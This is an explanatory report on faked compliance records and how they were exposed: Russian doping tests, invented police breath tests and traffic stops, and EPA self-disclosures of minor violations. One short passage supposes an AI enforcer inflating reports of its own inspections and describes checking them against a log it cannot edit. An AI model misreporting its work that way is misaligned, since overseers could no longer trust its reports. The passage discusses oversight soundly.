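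Retesting worked better when the Moscow laboratory had never held the samples. No Russian athlete tested positive during the London Olympics, but when the IOC later retested samples from 25 Russian athletes, eight were positive. Scientists could by then detect traces of some steroids for much longer after use. One positive came from Yuliya Zaripova, who had won the steeplechase. A few weeks before the Games, the Moscow laboratory had found two steroids in her urine and recorded the sample as negative. Her London sample contained one of the same steroids.

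These retests do not show how common doping was, because nothing in McLaren's account suggests that the IOC chose the 25 athletes at random. Retesting is also limited to what is still in the bottle. It is a much stronger defence when an outside organisation takes half of each sample at the start, keeps it for years and chooses what to retest without warning.

An ordinary known-answer test would probably have missed the cover-up, because the scientists were good at finding drugs and the cheating began only after they had found one. If WADA had sent in a disguised test sample that wasn't linked to a Russian athlete, RUSADA might have recognised it as a test, or the ministry might have had no reason to hide the result. The test would have needed a false collection form in the name of someone the ministry wanted to protect.

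### How the evidence held up

McLaren relied on Rodchenkov for many of the documents, but he could check them. Since January 2012, WADA had required laboratories to enter all their results in ADAMS, so he could compare each email ordering a SAVE with the result the laboratory had filed. The investigators also recovered deleted files and checked when the documents had been created.

Schmid and colleagues confirmed the existence of the Disappearing Positive Methodology and the sample swapping. Scientists working for the IOC examined 127 bottles from Russian athletes at Sochi and found multiple tampering marks on 25. Thirteen samples contained more salt than is plausible for human urine, which fitted Rodchenkov's account of adding salt to make the clean urine match the original. One of the 13 came from a bottle with no tampering marks, so an unmarked cap did not prove that a sample was genuine.

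The commission found that not all of the almost 1,000 athletes McLaren had linked to the scheme had benefited from false negatives, since some had no SAVE order and the evidence against others was too weak. It also could not establish who had started or led the scheme. Rodchenkov swore that Mutko knew about it and helped direct it, but the commission thought a single email apparently referring to the minister by his initials was not enough to prove his involvement.

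The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) similarly distinguished between proof that the laboratory hid positives and proof that a particular athlete's result was one of them. In a 2016 case between the Russian and International Paralympic Committees, the Russian side chose not to cross-examine McLaren and called no evidence against him, so the court treated his evidence as uncontradicted. A later CAS award again set out his findings about the laboratory. But in February 2018 the court overturned the IOC's sanctions on 28 Russians who had competed at Sochi, because the evidence against each of them was insufficient.

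The laboratory's own database could help fill that gap. In October 2017 WADA obtained a copy covering January 2012 to August 2015, which its investigators judged authentic. In January 2019 it retrieved at least 23 terabytes of data from the laboratory, according to The Insider. The NZ Herald reported that investigators found someone had altered the data in almost every case, by removing failed tests or lowering the recorded amount of a drug. Most of the changes came after September 2018, when Russia had already agreed to hand over the data. In December 2020 CAS imposed two years of restrictions on Russian sport over the data, half what WADA had asked for.

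WADA suspended the Moscow laboratory in November 2015 and withdrew its accreditation the following April. This stopped the laboratory from reporting positive samples as negative, but the earlier WADA inquiry had also found that the ministry had a conflict of interest because it both oversaw the laboratory and pursued medals. A new director would have faced the same pressure as long as the ministry controlled the laboratory's budget and could learn which athlete each sample came from.

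## Police officers who invented breath tests and traffic stops

The Moscow laboratory hid real violations, and the stored urine later helped to prove it. Police officers in Australia, Ireland and the United States recorded roadside checks that never took place, so investigators had nothing to retest and had to look for other traces that a real check would have left. The officers were frontline staff supplying a count to their superiors, and the drivers had no part in it.

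### Breath tests in Victoria

Police in the Australian state of Victoria test drivers' breath by having them blow through a disposable straw into a hand-held device. The state's budget papers set an annual target for the number of tests, and the Transport Accident Commission, a state body, paid for some of the police operations. In September 2017 an anonymous complainant told the commission that officers were inventing tests on a large scale.

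An officer could fake a test by blowing into the device himself or holding a finger over its air valve. Police analysts assumed that an officer faking tests would work unusually fast, so they searched for runs of ten or more tests with no more than 30 seconds between them. They found 258,509 such tests, about 1.5% of the 17,726,244 that officers had recorded from July 2012 to December 2017. In May 2018 the force announced that officers had falsified about that many tests.

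Many officers objected that an efficient team could work that fast honestly, and they turned out to be right. In *Investigation into the falsification of Preliminary Breath Tests within Victoria Police*, Comrie (2018), a former head of the force, reports that officers at the first sites his team observed carried out 532 genuine tests at an average of 26 seconds apart, including a run of 31 that would have looked suspicious to the analysts. He concluded that the number of false tests was probably well below 258,509, but that nobody could establish the true number. The search would also have missed anyone who faked tests slowly or a few at a time.

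The best evidence that the practice was widespread came from the officers. An ethics specialist held 20 discussions with more than 350 of them, after the chief commissioner had promised that the inquiry was not a witch-hunt. They confirmed it had gone on for a long time, and Comrie found that experienced officers commonly taught it to recruits. The force had disciplined individuals for faking tests since at least 1996 without stopping the practice.

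Investigators also compared the number of tests with the number of straws. An early count suggested that the force was 900,000 straws short over two years, but a fuller count found that it had bought 19.6 million, more than the 17.7 million tests. This surplus did not clear anyone, because it was about seven times the number of suspect tests. Officers could have faked all of those tests without using any straws, and the force would still have bought more straws than it recorded tests.

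The budget papers also set a target for 99.5% of tests to show that the driver was within the legal limit, so police missed it if more than 0.5% of tests found a driver over the limit. According to IBAC, the state's anti-corruption commission, part of the police budget for road safety depended on this measure. Officers told Comrie's inquiry that they had instructions to avoid detecting impaired drivers, and some genuine operations took place where such drivers were unlikely to appear. An invented test helped meet both targets because it added to the number of tests and had a negative result.

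### Breath tests in Ireland

Ireland's national police force, the Garda Síochána, had a much larger discrepancy. Crowe Horwath's *Review of Matters Related to Mandatory Intoxicant Testing* (2017) found that officers reported 3,498,400 checkpoint breath tests to the police computer system, PULSE, from June 2009 to April 2017, but the counters on their devices registered only 2,040,179. Officers therefore reported 1,458,221 more tests than the devices counted, an excess of 71%. The Medical Bureau of Road Safety recorded the counter readings when it recalibrated each device every six months.

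The true gap is probably larger, because the counters also recorded tests after collisions and at ordinary traffic stops. Crowe Horwath roughly estimated 404,700 such tests, based on officers' accounts of how often they used the devices. That would leave only about 1.64 million tests for the checkpoints.

Managers mostly wanted checkpoints, and the breath tests were a by-product. PULSE accepted a checkpoint as valid only if the officer reported at least one test. Some officers were supposed to run three checkpoints on a shift but had time for only one, so they reported two and made up the figures for the second. Senior officers often authorised far more checkpoints than they expected anyone to run. One explained, "I schedule 10 checkpoints in the hope that 3 might get done". But officers on patrol felt they had to account for the ones they missed. Many senior officers denied that there were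 any targets, but Crowe Horwath found some in divisional plans, as well as a national plan to increase checkpoints by 10% a year.

Some of the inflation was probably innocent. From 2010, PULSE had a field for the number of vehicles "stopped and controlled". The call-takers who entered the data were instructed that this meant the number of drivers breathalysed, but officers were given no definition until 2016, when one appeared on page 829 of a 913-page document. An officer who stopped 30 cars and tested ten of the drivers could easily be recorded as having done 30 tests.

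The Policing Authority (2017), which oversees the force and commissioned the review, remarked that poor training never seemed to cause underestimation. If the errors had been random, some divisions should have reported too few tests, but none did. However, the confusion over "stopped and controlled" would also have pushed the figures up, so the pattern does not prove that officers were lying. Crowe Horwath could not explain why the excess was 9% in Kerry and 385% in Tipperary. A Garda assistant commissioner estimated that checking every recorded call about a checkpoint would take 21 years.

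Since August 2017, PULSE has calculated the number of tests from each device's start and end readings, so officers can no longer simply phone in a number. They could still raise the counter by blowing into the device, as officers did in Victoria.

New Zealand's police found a way to catch some officers who fake breath tests. Their devices store the time and location of each test, and in August 2025 staff noticed a series that seemed to come from a moving vehicle. They then searched for consecutive tests on one device, no more than 90 seconds apart, whose locations implied a speed above 20 km/h. New Zealand Police's *Proactive Release of Breath Screening Test issue information* (2026) reports 30,961 such tests between July 2024 and September 2025, or 0.58% of the total, and employment investigations into about 120 people. Speed is better evidence than the short intervals between tests used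 in Victoria, because a checkpoint stays in one place. The search still misses officers who fake tests in a parked car. Victoria's devices could also have recorded locations, but the force had not switched that function on.

### Traffic stops in Connecticut

The false records in Connecticut entered a database that the state uses to monitor whether police treat drivers differently because of their race. A 1999 law requires police to report data on the drivers they stop, and the Connecticut Racial Profiling Prohibition Project analyses the reports. But superiors also looked at how many tickets each state trooper wrote. A trooper who invented a ticket to look productive could also add a made-up driver's race to the data used to detect profiling.

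In 2018 the state police learned that four troopers at one barracks had invented hundreds of tickets. The public didn't find out until 2022, when the newspaper group Hearst Connecticut Media reported it. The Project then audited the whole force.

The audit relied on the fact that a stop ending in a ticket should leave two records. The trooper reports the stop to the profiling database, and the ticket goes to the court system, which has no stake in how productive the trooper looks. The auditors could therefore look for reported tickets that the courts had never received, and for tickets in the court system that were missing from the profiling database. Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Commissions Independent Review of Falsified Reporting of Traffic Records* (2023) gives the results:

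| Mismatch | Period | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the profiling database, with no matching court record | 2014–2021 | at least 26,000 | 3.2% |
| In the court system, but missing from the profiling database | 2015–2021 | at least 16,000 | 2.4% |

The first figure is a cautious one. Newsday reported that the audit had identified more than 58,000 stops that may never have happened.

A missing court record could mean that the trooper invented the stop, or that he stopped a real driver, gave a warning and entered it as a ticket. The ticket might also be genuine but missing from the court database that the auditors used. News 12 Connecticut's *‘Witch hunt.’ Investigation clears most state troopers of writing false tickets* mentions two kinds of ticket that were missing from the database, non-moving violations and "town tickets". A typing error could also prevent two genuine records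 from matching.

The auditors identified 130 troopers with unusually large discrepancies, reasoning that occasional slips should be spread fairly evenly across the force. They did not try to work out which mismatches were deliberate. Singling out these troopers narrows the search, but it can still flag an honest trooper who writes a lot of town tickets. The comparison also can't test reports of stops that ended in a warning, because a warning produces no ticket for the courts.

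### How much the false stops distorted the racial data

The Wilton Bulletin (2023) reported the audit's finding that the false records made it look as if troopers had ticketed more white drivers and fewer minority drivers than they had. CT Mirror described this distortion only as potential.

The effect of false records on a trooper's data depends on which drivers he invents or leaves out. Suppose he tickets 100 drivers, 40 of them from minorities. If he adds 25 imaginary white drivers, the minority share in his data falls from 40% to 32%. If he also fails to report ten of the minority drivers, it falls to 26%, and his record may no longer stand out.

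The effect would be much smaller across the whole force. Suppose 30% of ticketed drivers really belonged to minorities, every false record described a white driver, and every missing record concerned a minority driver. With the audit's minimum percentages, the database would show a minority share of about 27%. That could hide a modest disparity across the state, but the errors would distort comparisons between individual troopers or barracks far more, because a few people can account for most of the false records in one place.

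### Separating lies from mistakes

Governor Lamont appointed Deirdre Daly, a former US attorney, to investigate independently with her law firm, Finn Dixon & Herling. Her team read internal emails and interviewed officers, which could provide evidence of intent that comparing databases cannot. CT Examiner's *Report Largely Clears State Police of Falsifying Traffic Stop Data* (2024) quotes the team's conclusion that 74 of the 81 serving troopers and constables identified in the audit were "not likely to have engaged in intentional misconduct". The team referred the other seven to internal affairs.

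One of the seven had apparently entered verbal warnings as tickets to look more productive to his supervisors, so the drivers and stops may have been real and only the tickets invented. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had tried to distort the racial data. They mostly blamed poor training and data entry, but according to Connecticut Public (2024), they also concluded that the state police had failed to respond effectively after learning about the four troopers in 2018.

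Troopers had good reason to resent the audit's publicity. Headlines about tens of thousands of fake tickets had put the whole force under suspicion, and a former federal prosecutor later found that most of the serving officers flagged by the audit had probably done nothing dishonest. Lamont called the former prosecutor's report a vindication and blamed almost all of the problems on "sloppiness".

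Ken Barone, who had worked on the audit, replied that people were paying too much attention to the 26,000 stops. He told Connecticut Public that the Project had found 110,000 unreliable records, including 52,000 duplicates that made one stop look like several and 38,000 records with more than seven errors each. These two groups and the 26,000 stops add up to 116,000, so some records may belong to more than one group. The ACLU of Connecticut (2024), a civil liberties group, said that the more carefully it read the new report, the more concerned it became.

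Government Technology noted that the investigation by Daly's firm could assess few retired troopers and relied on the state police for the forensic review. The governor's spokeswoman replied that the firm had worked independently and had not taken the police at their word. The state police also ran an internal investigation of 13 troopers and three constables. In June 2024, *Commissioner Higgins Provides Update on Investigation Into Racial Profiling Data*, an announcement from the state's public safety department (DESPP), reported that this investigation was under administrative review. DESPP also appointed a compliance consultant and a data scientist.

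Daly and the auditors could both be right, because she was judging whether troopers had lied and they were judging whether the records were accurate. A duplicate entered by accident distorts the racial data as much as one entered on purpose, so clearing most of the troopers did not make the database reliable.

Connecticut Public (2023) reported that the Project also proposed auditing local police departments at random, although it did not suspect a widespread problem there. Random audits would check a department's records even if no newspaper had exposed the department's officers.

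### What a second record can expose

Comparing two records of the same event works well against invention, but it depends on what the officer did and who controls the second record:

| What the officer does | Second record | Do the records disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a checkpoint that never took place | Counter on the breath-test device | Yes |
| Blows into the device himself | Counter on the device | No |
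| Fakes several tests while driving along | Locations stored by the device | Yes |
| Reports a ticket he never wrote | Court record | Yes |
| Tickets a real driver for something trivial | Court record | No |
| Arrests a stand-in supplied by a gambler | Court record | No |

A second record is most useful when the person being checked cannot change it and its keeper gains nothing from a high count. The medical bureau that collected readings from the Irish device counters had nothing to gain, but officers could still change the counts to some extent, and they had a reason to inflate them once PULSE began taking its figures from the counters. Connecticut's court records came closer to meeting both conditions, because a trooper could not have created a matching record without sending the court a ticket.

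Matching can't expose token violations that really took place, such as tickets for a broken light or New York's accommodation arrests. It may even encourage them, since officers who can no longer invent tickets still have to reach the expected numbers. Supervisors who introduce matching should watch whether the share of minor offences rises as mismatches disappear.

An AI enforcer that reports on its own work needs the same check. If it reports inspecting 1,000 documents, its supervisor can compare that number with a separate log of the files it opened, as long as the enforcer cannot write to the log. Even if the log lists all 1,000, the supervisor still cannot tell from it whether the enforcer looked for anything serious.

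### False records as training data

A machine-learning system trained on these databases would learn from everything officers reported, including the events they invented. Suppose police carry out 1,000 genuine breath tests on one road and ten drivers fail, a rate of 1%. Officers then add 1,000 invented tests, all negative, and the recorded rate falls to 0.5%. On a second road, honest officers test 1,000 drivers and seven fail, a rate of 0.7%. A model trained to predict where drivers fail most often would rank the second road higher. A force that used it to direct patrols would move officers away from the road with more drunk drivers.

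Collecting more data would not help if officers kept inventing tests in the same way, because the errors are all in the same direction and do not average out. The usual check, which measures how well a model predicts data held back from training, would not reveal the problem either. The held-back data would contain the same proportion of invented tests, so the model could score very well by predicting what officers would make up.

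If a model used the Connecticut ticket reports to estimate how often a trooper tickets minority drivers, tickets for imaginary white drivers would make that trooper look fairer than he was. If developers instead trained it to detect fraud by treating every report without a court record as fake, it might learn to recognise town tickets rather than fake ones.

Deleting all the unmatched records would remove many invented tickets but also some genuine ones, and it would not restore the 16,000 or more tickets that troopers never reported. Developers could keep the unmatched records separate and have people investigate a random sample to estimate how many are false. They would also need to test the model on stops that someone has verified independently, for example from video, since agreement with the original database shows only that the model has learned to reproduce it.

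## Companies that reported small violations to the US environmental regulator

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered companies lower fines if they find, report and correct their own violations. In the first few years, most of what they reported was missing paperwork. A company might report missing paperwork to keep inspectors away from worse problems. But the way the EPA calculates fines gives even a company with no such plan a reason to report paperwork failures but not pollution. Comparing two records, which exposed doubtful traffic tickets in Connecticut, can't show whether a company was trying to distract inspectors, because the paperwork really was missing.

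### Which part of the fine the EPA waives

Before the EPA created its Audit Policy, some companies had gone to regulators after discovering that a practice they thought harmless was causing illegal emissions, and had received large fines. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) points out that a company can't fix violations it doesn't know about, but looking for them produces documents and witnesses that a regulator could use against it. The EPA created the policy to address this problem.

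A fine for breaking environmental law generally has two parts. The gravity part punishes the company according to how serious the violation was, and the economic-benefit part takes back what the company gained by not complying. The Audit Policy reduces only the gravity part. A factory that skips several months of waste sampling and then reports it can escape the gravity part but still owes what the sampling would have cost. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) gives this example and explains that companies could otherwise gain by breaking the rules deliberately and confessing later.

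The EPA waives the whole gravity part of the penalty if a company meets nine conditions. The company must find the violation through a systematic audit or compliance system, not through a check the law already requires. It must report the violation within 21 days, before the EPA or anyone else would probably have found it. It usually has 60 days to correct the problem, and must prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. Repeat violations don't qualify, nor do violations that caused serious harm, may have created an imminent danger or broke the terms of an earlier order. A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets 75% off the gravity part.

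### Batteries and missing forms

The EPA used the number of disclosures as evidence that the policy was working. In May 2000 it announced that about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Pfaff and Sanchirico wanted to know what the companies had disclosed, so they went through the files of 137 cases from 1994 to 1999, which contained about 3,400 violations. They compared these with the EPA's ordinary cases from the same years:

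| | Self-reported | Ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Mean proposed fine per violation | $5,674 | $17,800 (administrative cases); $527,236 (court cases) |

The proposed fines are the amounts before any reduction for disclosure, so the discount does not explain the gap.

In March 1998 an EPA newsletter highlighted 600 violations by the telephone company GTE at 314 facilities. Of these, 511 were failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites, and the other 89 were missing plans for diesel spills. Pfaff and Sanchirico suspect that most of the battery sites were switching stations and that the EPA counted each battery separately. Ten other telecommunications companies soon reached agreements covering another 1,300 violations, again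 mostly failures to report.

A missing form can be a serious violation if it leaves the local fire service unaware that a building contains dangerous chemicals. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore used fines as a rough measure of severity, and found that self-reported violations were usually milder, even among violations of the same law. Under the main hazardous waste law, for example, the mean fine was $468 for self-reported violations and $20,537 in administrative cases. The exceptions included two sections of the law on telling communities about hazardous chemicals, where self-reported violations drew higher fines.

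Three large cases, including GTE's, accounted for 1,493 of the 3,400 violations. But when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case, reporting failures still made up more than 70%.

The mix of violations that companies should have reported is harder to know. The ordinary cases reflect what EPA inspectors chose to look for, so they don't show how common each kind of violation is. If nine in ten of all violations were missing forms, companies that honestly reported everything they found would produce much the same percentages. Pfaff and Sanchirico chose the ordinary cases as a benchmark because they show which violations regulators think are worth pursuing. The comparison is good evidence that the policy brought in few such violations, but it can't show that companies knew about serious violations and held them back.

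### The "red herring" explanation

Pfaff and Sanchirico say it is "tempting to speculate" that at least a few companies disclosed minor violations to distract the EPA from major ones. A company might disclose 600 paperwork violations if it hoped to satisfy the regulators' "enforcement appetite" and make a later inspection less likely or less thorough. The EPA might accept this if it cared about how many companies it had acted against and not about what they had done. Pfaff and Sanchirico discussed the idea with EPA staff, but the answers were inconclusive. Official policy did not allow disclosures to affect the chance of an inspection, although some EPA programmes did reward good behaviour.

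They offer no example of a company that did this. Showing that the batteries were token violations would require evidence that GTE had worse violations to hide, or at least that it reported the batteries to avoid inspections. The plan would also work only if regulators searched less after an easy success. Researchers have tested for this effect in financial auditors by planting errors for them to find.

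### When it pays to report

Pfaff and Sanchirico also give an explanation that involves no distraction at all. Suppose a violation carries a total fine F, and the EPA will waive a share x of it if the company comes forward. The company thinks there is a probability p that the EPA will find the violation anyway. If it reports, it pays F(1 − x). If it stays silent, it pays pF on average. Reporting is cheaper when

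F(1 − x) < pF, or x > 1 − p.

The fine, F, cancels out, so a large fine gives a company no more reason to stay silent than a small one. Its decision depends on what share of the fine the EPA can waive.

GTE's case fits this well. The EPA waived $2.38 million and left the company to pay $52,264, which makes x about 0.98. Here is how a violation like that compares with an invented emissions case in which x is only 0.3, if both carry a total fine of $1 million and the chance of detection is 10%:

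| | Unreported batteries | Illegal emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Waivable share of the fine (x) | 0.98 | 0.3 |
| Cost of reporting | $20,000 | $700,000 |
| Average cost of staying silent | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Report | Stay silent |
| Reporting pays if the chance of detection exceeds | 2% | 70% |

Plausibly, x is lower for emissions. A company that fails to file a form saves some clerical work and legal fees, while one that pollutes illegally may have avoided buying expensive equipment. The EPA can't waive the part of the fine that recovers those savings. Some elements of the gravity part, such as the adjustment for company size, also don't shrink when the violation is minor.

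Suppose 1,000 companies each have one paperwork violation and one emissions violation. If they all follow the formula, the EPA receives 1,000 reports about paperwork and none about emissions. It would receive the same reports if the companies were all trying to distract it. The pattern that Pfaff and Sanchirico found is therefore weak evidence that companies intend to distract the EPA, however lopsided it looks.

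The formula also shows why the 75% discount is much less attractive than it sounds. A company that finds a violation by accident still pays at least a quarter of the fine if it reports, so reporting saves money on average only if the chance of detection is above 25%, even when the fine has no economic-benefit part.

The chance is probably far lower for most single sites. Stafford estimated that a typical hazardous waste site had a 1.87% chance of being inspected in a given year. If that were the whole risk, x would have to exceed 0.981, and even GTE's batteries would fall just short. But a violation can also be discovered in later years, and a company with many sites faces a much greater risk. If each of 229 sites independently had that chance of inspection, the chance of at least one inspection within a year would be almost 99%. Inspectors could then ask about the other sites, which gives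 a large company an ordinary reason to report the same missing form at hundreds of sites at once.

There is only a little evidence on what share of the total fine was economic benefit. Pfaff and Sanchirico knew this share for seven self-reported cases besides GTE's. In five it was 2% or less, as their explanation predicts, but in the other two it was about a third and about two thirds. Based on fines alone, those two companies should have reported only if they thought the chance of detection was above a third and two thirds respectively. They may have thought so, or they may have had some other reason to report.

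The policy's conditions also exclude many pollution cases. The EPA (2021) explains that violations a company finds through legally required monitoring are generally ineligible. This rules out most breaches of permits to discharge pollutants into water, because those permits require regular monitoring. Unauthorised discharges into water were the largest category in the ordinary administrative cases, at 11%, but hardly appeared among the self-reported ones. It may also cost companies less to find missing forms than leaks, and they may worry that admitting to pollution will bring private lawsuits.

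### What happened to companies that came forward

A red herring is only worth the trouble if it keeps inspectors away. Stafford tested this on about 631,000 hazardous waste sites, of which 325 had disclosed a violation in 2001. Disclosure cut a site's chance of an inspection in 2002 by about four-fifths on average. The drop was largest for sites with a recent record of violations:

| Chance of inspection in 2002 for a typical site | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
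|---|---|---|
| No violations found, 1997–2001 | 1.57% | 0.12% |
| At least one violation found, 1997–2001 | 15.33% | 0.08% |

Stafford concluded that companies could disclose violations to distract the regulator, then commit more serious ones during the resulting "enforcement holiday". She did not check whether any company had done this. Only about 5 in 10,000 sites disclosed anything, so the holidays made little difference to enforcement as a whole.

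Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found a smaller effect, and for different companies. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations under the Clean Air Act with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections and violations over the previous two years. Inspections of the disclosing facilities fell by 17% relative to the others. Those with clean records had 23% fewer inspections, but the researchers found no evidence of a drop for those with poor records, which have the most to gain from distracting the regulator.

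The studies cover different laws and periods, so both could be right. Stafford's estimate depends on a statistical model of why companies disclose, and on the assumption that state immunity laws affect disclosures but not inspections. Toffel and Short followed the same facilities before and after they disclosed, for up to five years, and their more modest figure seems the safer guide to how inspectors usually respond. It also fits what EPA staff told them. A former EPA lawyer said the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag", and one inspector said that a facility making mistakes in one area was probably making them in others.

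To see whether disclosing companies became cleaner, Toffel and Short also counted toxic releases outside normal operations, such as those from ruptured tanks. They found that these fell by 20% after disclosure. Again the improvement came from facilities with clean records. This counts against the idea that companies were typically using disclosure as cover for worse behaviour. However, companies report these releases themselves, so one that was hiding pollution might leave them out, and the average could fall even if a few companies were doing this.

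In the journal version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that companies that disclosed violations improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, and that the reduction in inspections was justified. The toxic releases are better evidence of improvement than compliance records, because the releases don't depend on how often inspectors visit.

Research on environmental auditing more generally has produced mixed results. *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2012) describes one study in which facilities complied better with air pollution rules if their parent company had an auditing programme. Another study, of hazardous waste producers in Michigan, found no significant long-term effect. Guerrero and Innes found that state laws giving self-auditing companies limited immunity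 from penalties tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it because companies then had less reason to prevent violations.

*Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) cites earlier work showing that facilities were more likely to disclose violations after a recent inspection or enforcement action. Companies with something to hide may have been trying to distract an attentive regulator. But an inspection also raises p, so a company that only wanted the discount would become more willing to report too.

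### Automatic decisions since 2015

The EPA now handles most disclosures through eDisclosure, an online system it launched in December 2015. The EPA (2015) expected the system to resolve "more routine types of disclosures" quickly. According to the EPA, the system sorts disclosures into two categories. Category 1 is mainly for violations of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, the law that GTE broke by not reporting its batteries. If a company certifies that it has met all the conditions, the system automatically issues a notice that the company owes no penalty. Category 1 excludes failures to report a chemical release and violations that brought the company a significant economic benefit.

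Almost everything else falls into Category 2, where the company receives only an automatic letter acknowledging its disclosure. If the EPA later considers taking action, it then decides whether to reduce the fine. It spot-checks Category 1 disclosures and screens Category 2 disclosures for signs of crime or imminent danger.

A company that reports a missing chemical inventory can have the matter closed automatically, while one that reports illegal emissions admits to them without knowing what it will pay. Automatic closure is a sensible way to save staff time, but it gives companies another innocent reason to report paperwork violations first. Disclosures had risen by 75% since the launch, to about 545 a year, according to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018). More than half came under the emergency planning law.

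The policy was still in force in 2026. The EPA's web page *Small Business Compliance*, updated that January, directs companies to eDisclosure and describes a renewed emphasis on the agency's self-disclosure policies. D'Angelo and Green (2025), in *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration*, saw the EPA shifting from adversarial enforcement towards voluntary disclosure and helping companies to comply.

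If that shift means fewer inspections, the formula predicts fewer disclosures, with a larger share of them about paperwork. If the chance of detection falls from 10% to 2%, the EPA must waive 98% of the fine instead of 90% to make reporting worthwhile. A larger share of paperwork disclosures in the next few years could therefore result from weaker enforcement, even if no company is trying to distract anyone.

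### Data that could separate the explanations

Most of the case files that Pfaff and Sanchirico used gave only the total fine. The most useful missing figure is the share of each fine that the regulator could waive, both for violations that companies reported and for those that inspectors found.

Suppose a company also expects disclosure to bring fewer inspections, and that this is worth an amount H to it. Reporting then pays when

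x > 1 − p − H/F.

The size of the fine now matters, because H makes more difference when F is small. If a violation carries a $20,000 fine, the EPA can waive only 30% of it, and the chance of detection is 10%, then reporting costs $14,000 and staying silent costs $2,000 on average. A company that cares only about the fine stays silent, but one that values fewer inspections at $50,000 reports. Many disclosures of violations with small fines that the EPA could hardly reduce would be evidence that companies wanted something besides the discount.

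Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed an experiment to test the same thing. In some areas, the EPA would announce that disclosing a violation had no effect on the chance of an inspection, and it would have to convince companies that this was true. If companies had been disclosing to avoid inspections, they should then report fewer minor violations. If they wanted only the discount, they should report about as many as before.

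Even a clear drop would not prove that the companies had something to hide, since inspections take up staff time at honest companies too. The EPA would also need to inspect a random sample of companies soon after they disclosed, along with similar companies that had not. Finding more serious violations at the companies that disclosed would strengthen the case that their disclosures were a red herring, though badly run companies may have more violations of every kind.

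Since October 2026, the project Eyes on Environmental Enforcement has made it easier for outsiders to study what the EPA does. *Eyes on Environmental Enforcement Provides Online Access to EPA Enforcement Records* (Bergeson, 2026) names Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative among the groups involved. Enforcement records can help outsiders learn how the agency responded to a disclosure, but not what else the company knew when it made one. The best evidence of that would be the company's own audit report, but the EPA has promised not to request these reports routinely, so that companies won't be afraid to write them.

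## An experiment on auditors given easy errors to find

A company that reports small violations to distract a regulator hopes that inspectors will search less after an easy success. Luippold (2009), in *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings*, tested a similar tactic on financial auditors. He hid one serious misstatement in a set of accounts and added easier errors for some of the auditors to find. The easy errors did not protect the company, and in one group they may have made the auditors more suspicious. Directing auditors to accounts without errors seems to have worked better.

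### The accounts of a cardboard box maker

The 76 auditors had four years' experience on average, and about two-thirds worked for the Big Four accounting firms. Each carried out an analytical review of the accounts of Flexpack, a fictional manufacturer of cardboard boxes. In an analytical review, auditors compare this year's figures with those of earlier years and look for changes that have no obvious explanation. They use these reviews to decide which accounts to test in detail, and for some accounts they do no other check.

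All the auditors received accounts with the same serious misstatement. Flexpack had left out about $450,000 of staff pay, which let it beat stock market analysts' profit forecast. Luippold split the missing amount between sales and administrative staff to make it harder to spot. Each half was still more than twice the instructions' $100,000 threshold for a significant error.

He then varied two things. Half of the auditors read a warning from Flexpack's management that the person who kept the records of long-term assets had left, and that her replacement came from the factory floor with very little accounting experience. Separately, 36 auditors received accounts with two easy errors in those long-term assets. One understated the year's depreciation on furniture by about $450,000. The other wrote off about $450,000 too much goodwill, the premium a company pays when it buys another business.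 The two errors cancelled out, so Flexpack could admit to both without losing any profit, which made them good token violations. In a pilot test, people with audit experience rated the difficulty of these errors at 3.4 and 2.6 out of 10, compared with 6.4 for the missing pay.

### How Luippold scored the auditors

The auditors could list as many suspected errors as they liked, so one of them could have caught the misstatement by naming nearly every account. In a real audit, somebody has to follow up each suspicion, and false ones use up time. Luippold therefore gave an auditor who missed the misstatement a score of 0, and scored the others like this:

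score = 1 ÷ (1 + number of false suspicions)

The score is the chance that a colleague who picked one item at random from the auditor's list, leaving out the easy errors, would pick the misstatement in staff pay. The easy errors were real, so naming them did not lower the score. An auditor who named staff pay and made no false accusations scored 1. One who also wrongly suspected the inventory, the leases and the customers' unpaid bills scored 0.25.

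| What the auditors received | Auditors | Found the misstatement | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning and no easy errors | 19 | 6 (32%) | 0.19 |
| Easy errors alone | 19 | 6 (32%) | 0.17 |
| Warning about accounts that were clean | 21 | 5 (24%) | 0.04 |
| Warning about accounts with easy errors | 17 | 8 (47%) | 0.27 |

One sentence in the dissertation swaps the first two scores, but its table and statistical tests agree on the order given here.

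Luippold knew what was wrong with the accounts, so the experiment worked as a known-answer test. Of the 76 auditors, 25 (32.9%) found the misstatement, while 30 of the 36 who were given easy errors found one.

### Did the planted errors backfire?

When auditors got no warning, six out of 19 found the misstatement in the group given easy errors, and six out of 19 found it in the group without them. This is weak evidence that token violations are harmless, because the groups were small. The margin of error on the comparison is about 30 percentage points in each direction, so the easy errors could have helped or hurt Flexpack quite a lot without the experiment detecting it.

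More surprisingly, among the auditors who read the warning, those who found easy errors where management had told them to look scored 0.27 on average, against 0.04 for those who found the same accounts clean. If the easy errors made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this large (the p-value) would be 0.02. Researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. Luippold suggests that the errors confirmed the auditors' sense of risk and made them look harder at everything else.

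However, a dishonest manager would want to compare planting errors with doing nothing. Eight of the 17 auditors whom management pointed to easy errors found the misstatement, compared with six of the 19 who received neither tactic, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Luippold also tested whether the effect of easy errors depended on the warning, and the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). The planted errors may have backfired, and the experiment found no evidence that they protected Flexpack.

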